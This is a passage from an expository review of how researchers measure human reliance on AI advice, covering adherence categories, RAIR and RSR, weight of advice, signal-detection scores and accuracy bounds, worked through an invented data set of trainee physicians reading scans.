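In the invented data set, the trainees correctly adhered to the advice 124 times and wrongly adhered 30 times. They correctly overrode it 20 times and wrongly overrode it 26 times. These are the same groups as on the traditional view, except that appropriate reliance is split in two. The names describe what people did, so there is no need to say, awkwardly, that somebody "relied appropriately" by rejecting the advice.

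The four shares are useful for rereading older studies. In a yes-or-no task, researchers can work them out from three figures that papers often publish: the system's accuracy, the share of advice that people followed and the accuracy of their final decisions. The formula for correct adherence is:

correct adherence = (AI accuracy + adherence + final accuracy − 100%) / 2

For the trainees, this is (75 + 77 + 72 − 100) / 2 = 62%, or 124 of 200 decisions. Subtracting 62% from 75%, 77% and 72% gives the shares of wrong overrides (13%), wrong adherence (15%) and correct overrides (10%), respectively.

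Schoeffer and colleagues applied this calculation to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI system was right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations followed 85.9% of its recommendations and were right in 61.5% of cases. They overrode right advice in 10.0% of all cases and wrong advice in 4.1%. Overriding at random would have produced roughly the same split, because the system gave about twice as much right advice as wrong advice. The participants' overrides therefore showed almost no ability to spot the system's mistakes, which readers could not have learned from the published accuracy alone.

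Schoeffer and colleagues also apply over-reliance and under-reliance to a whole set of decisions. People over-rely if the share of advice they follow is larger than the share that is correct, and under-rely if it is smaller. The advice was correct 75% of the time and the trainees followed it 77% of the time, so they over-relied slightly. The gap of two percentage points is the difference between wrong adherence (15%) and wrong overrides (13%).

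This overall label can hide serious mistakes, because a person can follow the right number of recommendations but choose the wrong ones to follow. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of ten recommendations, seven of them right, of which a person follows seven. Overall, the person neither over-relies nor under-relies. If they follow the seven right recommendations and override the three wrong ones, they get every decision right. If they follow all three wrong recommendations and override three right ones, they get only four decisions right.

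### When appropriate reliance is only accuracy

The adherence scheme clearly shows a weakness of the traditional view. When there are only two options, the share of appropriate reliance equals accuracy. A person who follows correct advice is right, and so is one who rejects wrong advice, because only one other answer is left. These two kinds of appropriate reliance therefore account for all the correct final decisions. The trainees, for example, score 72% on both measures.

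So in a yes-or-no task, a researcher who reports both accuracy and the traditional share of appropriate reliance is reporting the same result twice. A change in that share also doesn't show how people's use of advice has changed, because the share rises if people get better at the task without the system, or if the system improves and people go on accepting everything. If the trainees had accepted all the advice without looking at the scans, 75% of their decisions would have counted as appropriate reliance, more than the 72% they actually achieved. The total of beneficial decisions on the dominance view has the same problem, because it also consists of all the correct final decisions.

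The remedy is to report the parts separately. Following right advice is reliance on the system, and rejecting wrong advice is reliance against it. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), a forerunner of Schemmer and colleagues' work, already treated appropriate reliance as two-dimensional, in that people should rely on the AI when its advice is right and on themselves when it is wrong. On the traditional view, the trainees followed right advice 124 times and rejected wrong advice 20 times. On the appropriateness view, which omits cases where the trainees already agreed with the system, they did so 36 and 18 times.

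Schemmer and colleagues applied this separation in an experiment where 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. Half of them also saw an explanation that highlighted the words behind the verdict. When people were wrong at first and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer 30% of the time without explanations and 39% with them. When they were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time without explanations and 69% with them. The explanations seem to have helped people accept right advice without making them much more likely to accept wrong advice.

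Final decisions were 54% accurate without explanations and 56% accurate with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The traditional share of appropriate reliance would have been just as uninformative, because the task was yes-or-no. The evidence for the effect on right advice is not strong, since the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). But accuracy changed significantly more from initial to final answers in the group with explanations, which makes the finding more credible.

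Experts can show an even larger gap between the two parts. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions. Their relative AI reliance averaged 10%, and their relative self-reliance averaged 86%. They resisted most of the wrong advice but also ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them. A single combined score would make them look mediocre at using advice, when they hardly used it. Dermatologists with more medical experience relied on the AI less.

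Reporting the parts separately also shows when improving one makes another worse. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three interventions meant to help people use language models' advice appropriately. One, Implicit Answer, improved self-reliance in both of the study's tasks, but people needed significantly more time. The study concludes that a trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance may be hard to avoid, so researchers should decide which matters more for the particular use. Researchers who measure only one cannot detect this trade-off, yet Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of their 22 studies reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance.

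### Right advice with a wrong explanation

All these schemes treat advice as either right or wrong. Many systems also explain their advice, and the explanation can be wrong when the advice is right. For example, a system might correctly report a tumour but highlight healthy tissue as the reason. A system can also describe the relevant features correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion.

According to Raees and Papangelis, Morrison and colleagues extended the appropriateness view to explanations by examining whether people can distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones, as well as right advice from wrong advice. Labelling each explanation as right or wrong doubles the number of possible outcomes, from four to eight for disagreement cases and from eight to 16 for the full set.

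The addition changes how we interpret some errors. Suppose a trainee sees no tumour, and the system correctly reports one but highlights healthy tissue. The trainee checks the highlighted area, finds nothing there and keeps the wrong answer. On the appropriateness view, this is under-reliance, just as it would be if the trainee had stubbornly ignored the system. But the trainee examined the evidence and was right to reject it. Improving the explanations would be a better remedy here than telling people to trust the system more.

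The drawback is that each combination contains fewer decisions. The invented data set has only 12 cases in which a trainee gave up a right answer. If the explanation was wrong in a quarter of them, that combination would contain three cases, too few to support any conclusion. Researchers also need a standard for judging explanations. Explanations are harder to judge than yes-or-no answers because they may be partly right, or may sound sensible without describing how the system reached its answer.

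### Advice about as good as one's own answer

Another way to label reliance is by whether the advice was better than what the person would have done alone. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem the person would solve more effectively alone. Under-reliance is failing to use advice that is better than the person's own work.

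They set this out in a table with three rows, for advice that is better than the person's own answer, about as good, or worse. The columns show how the person responds to the advice, and the outcomes can be appropriate, benign or undesirable. The middle row is the important addition, because when the advice and the person's own answer are about equally good, choosing one over the other does little harm and there is no reason to label either choice an error.

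For yes-or-no answers, this comes close to the appropriateness view. The system's advice was better than the trainees' own answers in 60 cases, worse in 30 and equally good or bad in 110. The 18 repeated errors do not count as over-reliance, because the trainees would have done no better alone. However, the table includes the 110 confirmation cases, which Schemmer and colleagues leave out.

The comparison is more useful for work whose quality varies by degree, such as a treatment plan or a letter to a patient. An AI system's draft may contain a small mistake and still be better than what a tired physician would have written. Accepting that draft might count as over-reliance on the traditional view, because it contains a mistake, but not on Hunter and colleagues' definition. They also allow an organisation to take speed into account, so a quick and reasonably accurate answer may be better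 than a slow and perfect one. But the organisation has to decide in advance how much accuracy it will give up, so two hospitals could label the same decision differently.

The definition also depends on what the person would have done alone, which the test that Hunter and colleagues propose does not measure directly. In this test, called a *reliance drill*, investigators secretly put mistakes into the AI's output and check whether users notice. In one example, a medical student is asked which heart condition causes a particular sound, in a multiple-choice question. The investigators instruct a language model to give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, and the student fails the drill if they accept it.

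But a student who did not know the right answer might have chosen the same wrong one without help. This is over-reliance under the traditional view but not under Hunter and colleagues' own definition. They sensibly describe users who fail the drill as "potentially" over-reliant. The drill works best when investigators have good evidence that the user could do the task alone, as with experienced physicians answering routine questions.

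### Decisions with more than two options

So far, there have been only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice meant choosing the right one. With more options, a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. For example, suppose a patient has influenza, a trainee first suspects a cold, and the system suggests dengue fever. If the trainee sticks with the cold, the usual definition counts this as appropriate reliance, because the trainee rejected wrong advice. But the trainee's first answer, the system's advice and the final answer were all wrong, and in the table of eight combinations, that case is over-reliance under the traditional view.

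The contradiction arises because the eight combinations record only whether each answer was right. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong answers must be the same. With three diseases to choose from, the trainee and the system can both be wrong and still disagree. This case is not a confirmation case, although it has the same combination as one. If the trainee had switched from a cold to dengue fever, the system would have influenced the decision, but the combination would still have been wrong, wrong and wrong. The appropriateness view has no label for this switch either, because it covers only disagreements in which one side was right.

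The share of appropriate reliance also no longer equals accuracy. Every right final decision still comes from following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, but people can now reject wrong advice and choose another wrong answer. The share of appropriate reliance can therefore be higher than accuracy but never lower. Suppose people answer 100 questions with four options each, and the system is right on 70. They follow 60 of the 70 right answers and reject 20 of the 30 wrong ones, but answer only eight of those 20 questions correctly. Their share of appropriate reliance is 80%, while their accuracy is 68%.

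People can also choose an answer that neither they nor the system first proposed. In the Spanish experiment with criminal cases, most people who went wrong after seeing the false assessment chose "medium" instead of adopting it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes how the usual way of studying reliance excludes such answers by requiring the final answer to match either the person's initial prediction or the AI's. That restriction suits a yes-or-no task in which the two disagree, but not a diagnosis, where a surprising suggestion may lead a physician to consider a third disease. If the third disease is correct, the advice was useful even though it was wrong and the physician rejected it.

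Researchers can avoid these problems by recording the answers themselves and checking which of them match each other and the ground truth. There are eight possible patterns with two answer options, 14 with three, and 15 with four or more. Few studies will have enough data to analyse every pattern. A simpler solution is to record whether the person kept their answer, adopted the advice or chose something else, and whether the final decision was right. Researchers can then record that the trainee who stuck with the cold kept a wrong answer, without having to call the decision appropriate reliance or over-reliance.

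## Turning labels into scores

Researchers turn counts into fractions to compare studies of different sizes. The choice of denominator can matter as much as the label. In the invented data set, the trainees gave up a right answer for wrong advice 12 times. That is 6% of all their decisions, 13% of the disagreement cases, 24% of the cases with wrong advice, and 40% of the cases in which they could have made this mistake.

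These are the most common scores, calculated for the same 200 decisions:

| Score | What researchers count | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice | All decisions | 154/200 = 77% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the system's answer | Disagreement cases | 48/90 = 53.3% |
| Over-reliance (traditional) | Wrong advice followed | Cases with wrong advice | 30/50 = 60% |
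| Under-reliance (traditional) | Right advice rejected | Cases with right advice | 26/150 = 17.3% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice | Cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right | 36/60 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept | Cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong | 18/30 = 60% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Right final decisions | Disagreement cases | 54/90 = 60% |
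| Final accuracy | Right final decisions | All decisions | 144/200 = 72% |

Final accuracy is the most popular measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Ten studies reported RAIR, nine RSR, eight the agreement fraction, eight the switch fraction, and five accuracy after initial disagreement.

### Agreement and switching

Researchers can calculate the agreement fraction without knowing the right answers or the initial judgements, which makes it convenient for records of everyday work.

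However, the trainees' initial answers already matched the system's in 55% of cases. Two independent judges, one right 60% of the time and the other 75%, would agree equally often, because both would be right in 45% of cases and both wrong in 10%. The advice can explain at most the rise from 55% to 77%.

The switch fraction covers only disagreement cases. Some researchers may instead divide the switches by all decisions, which would give 24%, so a paper needs to state its denominator.

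Neither score measures whether people were right to follow the advice. Of the trainees' 48 switches, 36 were corrections and 12 were new mistakes. If they had made 18 corrections and 30 new mistakes, the switch fraction would still have been 53.3% and the agreement fraction 77%, but final accuracy would have been 54% instead of 72%.

### Partial switches in numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*, which *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) credits to Harvey and Fischer (1997):

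weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a trainee estimates that a tumour is 20 mm wide, the system says 30 mm, and the trainee settles on 26 mm. The trainee has moved 6 mm out of a possible 10, so the weight of advice is 0.6. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. (Anyone copying the formula from the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review should turn it upside down, because the printed version would give 1.67 here.)

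If people average their own estimate with the advice, this score is the weight they give to the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also converts it into a measure of how precise people seem to think the advice is compared with their own estimate. A weight of 0.5 implies that they consider both equally precise, and a weight of 0.75 that they consider the advice three times as precise.

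The distance between the final estimate and the advice is a simpler measure, but *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that it can be small either because the person moved a long way toward the advice or because they started close to it and did not move. The weight of advice is high in the first case and low in the second.

The formula is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the trainee had first estimated 29 mm and then settled on 26 mm, the weight of advice would be −3/1 = −3. If the first estimate had been 30 mm, the denominator would be zero and the score undefined. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, interprets negative values as a sign of distrust, because the person moves away from the advice. That makes sense when the first estimate and the advice are far apart, but when they differ by only 1 mm,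 the trainee may simply have measured the tumour again.

A few such values can distort an average. If a trainee has a weight of 0.5 in nine cases and −3 in the tenth, the mean is 0.15, although the trainee went halfway towards the advice almost every time. Researchers usually limit extreme values, but their limits differ. *GPT has become financially literate* asked people what monthly payment they would need to reach a financial goal, showed them the average answer from a GPT model, and replaced any weight below 0 with 0 and any weight above 1 with 1. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) allowed values from −5 to 5, to detect people who became more confident than the advice. The first rule would raise the trainee's mean to 0.45, and the second would leave it at 0.15. It is safest to report how many values were extreme or undefined, and to give the median as well.

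Different behaviour can also produce the same average. A mean of 0.6 may come from people who always move 60% of the way towards the advice, or from people who adopt it completely in six cases out of ten and ignore it in the other four. Only the second pattern is possible in a yes-or-no task, where the weight is 1 for a switch, 0 for a kept answer and undefined for a confirmation case. The mean weight is therefore the switch fraction.

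Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice does not show whether the change was an improvement. If the tumour was 22 mm wide, the trainee who moved from 20 to 26 mm doubled their error.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

The traditional rates do take correctness into account, but they include the confirmation cases, which raise the over-reliance rate relative to the under-reliance rate even if the advice changed nothing. The trainees' rates of 60% for over-reliance and 17.3% for under-reliance therefore can't by themselves show a serious problem with over-reliance.

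Other researchers use the same names for different fractions. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. They define over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that they did not switch to. Raees and Papangelis also count mistakes made after an initial disagreement, but they divide both kinds by the total number of disagreements.

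| Denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases with wrong advice, or all with right advice | 30/50 = 60% | 26/150 = 17.3% |
| Disagreement cases with wrong advice, or with right advice | 12/30 = 40% | 24/60 = 40% |
| All disagreement cases | 12/90 = 13.3% | 24/90 = 26.7% |

Depending on the row, the trainees' over-reliance was more than three times their under-reliance, equal to it, or half of it. The last row is the hardest to interpret because the trainees had twice as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice.

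Published rates are therefore comparable only if they have the same denominator. Srinivasan and Thomason report that doctors with high trust accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, counting only those that contradicted the doctor's first answer. A traditional rate for the same doctors would probably be higher, because it would also include mistakes that the doctor and the system shared from the start.

### RAIR and RSR

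RAIR measures how often people let the system correct them, and RSR how often they resist being misled. In a yes-or-no task, subtracting them from 100% gives Srinivasan and Thomason's under-reliance and over-reliance rates. (The formula for RSR in Raees and Papangelis's appendix is another misprint. It has the same expression above and below the line, so everyone would score 100%.)

Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed these scores, call the pair *appropriateness of reliance*. The ideal is 100% on both, but they don't expect anyone to reach it in practice, partly because some of a system's errors are random. People can learn to recognise errors that follow a pattern, such as a system always misreading blurred scans, but they have no way to spot random ones.

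Either score is easy to raise on its own. A person who always switches gets a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and a person who never switches gets the reverse. If people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the two scores add up to 100%. The trainees' scores add up to 120%, so they had some ability to tell when to switch. The scores of the dermatologists with a RAIR of 10% and an RSR of 86% add up to only 96%, so their high RSR is no evidence that they recognised wrong advice.

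A total above 100% doesn't prove that people evaluated the advice, either. People tend to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. If they keep the answers they are sure of and give up the others, they will score well without examining the system's reasoning.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine results across participants. Suppose one trainee switched to right advice in the only case where this was possible, and another did so in three cases out of nine. Pooling their decisions gives a RAIR of 4/10, or 40%, while averaging their individual scores (100% and 33%) gives 67%. Pooling gives more weight to people with more usable cases. Averaging weights everyone equally, so the first trainee's single decision counts as much as the second trainee's nine. Participants with no usable cases have no individual score, so RAIR may exclude some of the best performers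 and RSR some of the worst.

### Accuracy

Accuracy after initial disagreement is the average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of cases behind each. The trainees score 60% on all three measures. If they had switched to 54 of the 60 pieces of right advice and to all 30 pieces of wrong advice, their accuracy after disagreement would still have been 60%, but their RAIR would have been 90% and their RSR zero.

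The score also needs baselines for comparison. Trainees who never switched would be right in 30 of the 90 disagreement cases (33%), and trainees who always switched would be right in 60 (67%). A score of 60% is therefore much better than ignoring the system would achieve, but slightly worse than always accepting its answer.

Final accuracy across all 200 decisions shows the same pattern. The trainees reached 72%, between the 60% they achieved alone and the system's 75%. Raees and Papangelis also list a score called *AI effect on accuracy*, which divides the number of changes to a right answer by the number of times the system was right. Here it is 36/150, or 24%. The score leaves out the 12 new mistakes, so it can't fall below zero even when advice lowers accuracy.

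Schemmer and colleagues derived a condition for when people will do better than the system. Compared with accepting everything, people gain each time they keep a right answer against wrong advice, and lose each time they keep a wrong answer against right advice. If the confirmation cases make no difference, people beat the system when:

RSR × (cases first right, advice wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases first wrong, advice right)

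For the trainees, the left side is 0.60 × 30 = 18 and the right side is 0.40 × 60 = 24. They fall short by six decisions, the difference between their 144 right answers and the system's 150. With the same RAIR, they would have needed an RSR above 80%. The same two scores can lead to success in one study and failure in another, because the outcome also depends on how often the person and the system can correct each other.

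### Separating discrimination from willingness to accept advice

RAIR and RSR both mix how well people can tell good advice from bad with how willing they are to accept advice in general. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. It began as a way to describe observers who have to decide whether they are perceiving a faint signal or only noise. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to people deciding whether to accept advice that contradicts their own answer.

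The theory assumes that some advice seems more convincing than other advice, and that a person accepts advice when it seems convincing enough to exceed some threshold. Right advice seems more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, so with any threshold the person will accept some wrong advice and reject some right advice. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the difference between how convincing right and wrong advice seem on average, in units of their spread. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

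Researchers estimate both from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of right advice that people accept, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that they accept. On disagreement cases in a yes-or-no task, H is the RAIR and F is 1 − RSR. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. For example, z(0.50) is 0, the centre of the curve, and z(0.60) is about 0.25.

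The trainees accepted 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. Their d′ is therefore 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.51 if the terms are not rounded first, and their c is 0. A d′ of 0 would mean they could not tell right advice from wrong, so 0.51 is modest. A c of 0 means they had no general tendency to accept or reject advice. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a positive c as conservative, which here means reluctant to accept advice. A negative c means eager to accept it.

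Suppose the hospital redesigns the screen so that the advice looks more authoritative, and c falls from 0 to −0.5 while d′ stays the same. RAIR rises from 60% to 77% and RSR falls from 60% to 40%. The redesign would look helpful to a researcher who reported only RAIR and harmful to one who reported only RSR. But the trainees are as good at judging advice as before, because d′ is unchanged. Their accuracy after disagreement rises from 60% to 65% only because they follow the advice more often and the system is right in two-thirds of these cases.

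The sign of c depends on what researchers count as a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which uses signal detection to score how well people check AI-assisted work, counts correcting an error as a hit and changing something true as a false alarm. This coding leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive value means reluctance to correct the system.

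The scores also depend on which cases are counted. In a one-step study, researchers cannot isolate disagreement cases, so they have to use all the advice. The trainees followed 124 of 150 pieces of right advice (83%) and 30 of 50 pieces of wrong advice (60%), which would give a d′ of 0.69 and a c of −0.60. These scores make them seem better at discriminating than the disagreement cases alone did, and much too eager to accept. Both changes come from the confirmation cases, where the trainees mostly kept an answer they had already chosen. A d′ from a one-step study therefore partly measures people's ability to do the task on their own.

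Another problem is that in a small sample, a trainee may accept all the right advice they see, which makes H 1 and z(H) infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a common correction, which adds half a case to the number of hits and one case to the number of opportunities, and does the same for false alarms. A trainee who accepts all of three right suggestions and one of two wrong ones then has an H of 3.5/4 and an F of 1.5/3, for a d′ of 1.15. With so few cases, d′ reflects the correction as much as the trainee's performance, so it is better to estimate it from many decisions.

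The formulas also assume that right and wrong advice vary equally in how convincing they seem. Two rates are not enough to test this assumption. If it is false, a change in willingness may look like a change in discrimination.

### An experiment with hotel reviews

The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why this separation is useful. They analysed data from 199 of their 200 participants, excluding one who failed a check. Each participant judged whether each of 16 reviews was genuine or fake. The reviews came from a public collection of 400 genuine ones and 400 fake ones written by paid online workers, so the researchers knew the right answers.

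Participants rated their confidence before and after seeing the system's decision. For about half of them, highlighting also showed how strongly each word had influenced that decision, and in which direction. Everyone received feedback on two practice reviews but none afterwards. The researchers paid participants €5.83, plus 12 cents for each correct decision.

The system was right 86% of the time overall. To get enough wrong advice, the researchers chose eight reviews it had classified correctly and eight it had misclassified, each group half genuine and half fake. The advice in the study was therefore right only half the time, and the researchers did not tell the participants how accurate it was.

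| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in RAIR was borderline significant, and the small fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance over a whole study as complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system do better together than either does alone. Neither group met that standard, because final accuracy did not differ significantly from what people achieved alone.

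They interpret the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people without explanations could recognise wrong advice. This is doubtful, because the RAIR was 29.6%, which means these participants switched to right advice almost as rarely as they switched to wrong advice (28.1%). They resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted advice in general. Their d′, calculated from the group averages, is only 0.04, and their c is 0.56.

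With explanations, d′ is 0.23 and c is 0.40. People seem to have become slightly better at telling good advice from bad and somewhat more willing to accept advice in general. Schemmer and colleagues argue that explanations did not only make people accept more advice, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. The lack of a significant fall is weak evidence that RSR did not change, but the size of the fall supports their argument. If people had only become more willing to accept advice, the observed rise in RAIR would have come with a fall in RSR to about 63%, but RSR was 69.5%, with a standard error of about three points. The evidence for better discrimination is still suggestive at best, because each participant had only about four usable cases for each score.

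Trust showed the opposite pattern. Participants who trusted the system more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people more willing to accept advice but no better at judging it. Explanations had no measurable effect on trust. Schemmer and colleagues also report that explanations raised people's confidence and that this partly accounts for the higher RAIR. However, their results table shows that confidence rose more *without* explanations (0.19 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.06 with them), so this finding needs checking.

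The task may have limited what people could achieve. Most people are barely better than chance at detecting fake reviews, so participants had little knowledge with which to judge the advice. Schemmer and colleagues also suspect that answering first made people stick to their own answers, which would have lowered RAIR in both groups.

### How the amount of reliance limits accuracy

In a yes-or-no task, the share of advice people follow sets limits on how accurate they can be. Schoeffer and colleagues worked out these limits for studies without an initial judgement.

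The trainees received 150 pieces of right advice and 50 pieces of wrong advice, and overrode 46 of the 200. In the best case, all 46 overrides would have been of wrong advice. The trainees would then have had the system's 150 right answers and 46 more, or 98%. In the worst case, all 46 would have been of right advice, leaving 104 right answers, or 52%. Whenever people follow at least as much advice as is right, the limits are:

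lowest accuracy = AI accuracy − share of advice overridden

highest accuracy = AI accuracy + share of advice overridden

People who follow a smaller share of the advice than is correct must be overriding some correct advice, so they cannot reach 100% accuracy. Their highest possible accuracy is 100% minus the difference between the AI's accuracy and the share of advice they follow. If the trainees had followed only 60% of the advice, their accuracy could not have exceeded 85%. If they had followed less than 50%, they could not have matched the system's 75%.

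Schoeffer and colleagues also calculated what to expect from people who override at random. If the trainees had followed 77% of the right advice and 77% of the wrong advice, their accuracy would have been:

0.77 × 75% + 0.23 × 25% = 63.5%

Their actual accuracy of 72% is clearly better than this. Random overriding cannot beat a system that is right more than half the time, because most of the overrides will reject correct advice.

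Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score called Q to show where people fall between the limits. It is 0 at the lowest possible accuracy and 1 at the highest. The trainees' Q is (72 − 52) / (98 − 52), or 0.43. When people follow more pieces of advice than are correct, Q equals the share of their overrides that were correct, here 20 of 46.

The Q expected from random overriding depends on the system's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues recommend Q for comparing studies because, they argue, accuracy does not influence it. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, a quarter of random overrides will be correct, so the trainees would get a Q of 0.25 by chance. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants with static explanations had a Q of 0.29, compared with 0.53 for the baseline group in a study of explanations and fairness. The systems were right about 67% and 57% of the time, so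 random overriding would have given about 0.33 and 0.43. The second group did better, but part of the gap exists only because its system made more mistakes. Researchers should therefore report the chance value alongside Q.

Final accuracy also limits how much of the advice people can have followed. If the advice is 75% accurate and final accuracy is 72%, they may have followed anything from 47% to 97% of it. Two groups can therefore reach the same accuracy in very different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a system that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half its advice at random, which makes them 50% accurate. One kind of explanation leads people to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right, so they catch every mistake but reject a lot of good advice. Another leads them to follow 90%, including all the wrong advice. Both raise accuracy to 60%.

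*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier version of these limits, but one of its examples is wrong. It gives a range of 43.3% to 77.7% for a system that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow 90% of its advice. Overriding 10% of the advice can change accuracy by at most ten percentage points in either direction, so the correct range is 56.7% to 76.7%.

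Their pilot study shows how reliance can change while accuracy stays the same. They asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications with advice from a system that was right about eight of them. One group saw only the system's recommendation. A second group also saw the profit or loss it predicted for each option, and a third also saw how much each feature of the application mattered in the model. People who saw predicted profits and losses followed 71% of the wrong recommendations, while people who saw no explanation followed 62%. They also followed slightly more of the right recommendations (84% against about 80%). These differences offset each other, so accuracy was about 66% in both groups. The increase in over-reliance was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the study is more useful as an example of the arithmetic than as evidence about the effect of such explanations.

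Accuracy was close to the middle of the possible range, as Jakubik and colleagues had predicted, but this is higher than random overriding would produce. Across all three groups, participants followed about 76% of the advice. If they had chosen at random which recommendations to override, they would have been right 59% of the time. They were actually right 66.1% of the time, so they had some ability to spot the system's mistakes. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right 66.7% of the time.

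## Working out how much reliance would have been best

The participants in the loan study would have been slightly more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. Whether they should have depends on the standard for good reliance. Researchers may judge reliance by whether each decision was right, whether the person and the system together did better than either would alone, or whether the person made the best use of the information they had at the time.

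### Where the standards part

Schemmer and colleagues discuss an example they credit to Wang and colleagues, in which an automated system is right 99% of the time and a person 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues thought it appropriate for the person always to rely on the system.

Suppose the person follows the system's advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 99 right. Judged case by case afterwards, they over-relied once, and because they followed the system's only mistake, their traditional over-reliance rate is 100%. They also fall short of complementary performance, because their accuracy only matches the system's. Judged by what they knew at the time, however, they did nothing wrong, unless something suggested that this one piece of advice was mistaken.

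In a yes-or-no task, overriding the system makes a correct answer more likely only if the system's advice is more likely to be wrong than right. For a system that is right 99% of the time, a warning sign therefore justifies an override only if it is more than 99 times as common with wrong advice as with right advice.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the case-by-case standard *outcome-graded reliance*. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply it while deciding, and that identical decisions can be graded differently. For example, if two loan applications have the same details and receive the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice was appropriate in only one case, although no loan officer could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*: people should accept advice when they can expect the system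 to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

Reliance can also be perfect when graded by outcomes and still produce poor results. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them both recognise when it is right. They accept its right answers and work out the rest themselves, so Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. Neither misuses any advice, and both achieve complementary performance.

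What people can expect from a system depends on what they know about it. Someone who knows only its track record can do no better than always following it or never following it, whichever works better. A photographer who knows that automatic exposure fails on snow can override it there and trust it elsewhere. People can also use the advice itself to decide whether to rely on it. If a system rarely raises false alarms, a physician can accept its positive findings and scrutinize only its negative ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance has to allow for the limited information people have when they decide.

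Complementary performance, which Schemmer and colleagues use to define appropriate reliance, is a demanding standard. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. In one case it describes, advice helped people a great deal, raising their accuracy from 55% to 69%, but they did not achieve complementary performance because the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

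Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, reliance is appropriate only if it leads to higher accuracy than the person or the system would achieve alone. They point out that if all of a system's errors are random, people should always follow it when it is more accurate than they are, and never when it is less accurate. This policy only matches the accuracy of the better party, so nobody could meet the definition in such a case. To avoid this problem, they concentrate on tasks where a good share of the errors follow a pattern.

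Some readers will hesitate to call accepting 100 answers in a row without looking appropriate. Raees and Papangelis want to keep measures of appropriate reliance separate from measures of mere reliance. Fok and Weld themselves doubt that blind trust in a much better system is meaningful oversight, and they ask whether such a system should operate alone. That is a fair question about whether to involve a person at all, but it does not make rejecting more of the advice a better decision.

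### The framework of Guo and colleagues

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, showed how to calculate the best possible use of the available information. They started from a contradiction in earlier studies. People with AI often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

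The trainee physicians show the same pattern. They did better with advice than alone, but worse than the system. Yet their traditional rates were 60% for over-reliance and 17.3% for under-reliance.

Guo and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who has to choose between their own initial judgement and the AI's recommendation. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each is right in each kind of case, but does not know the answer to the case at hand.

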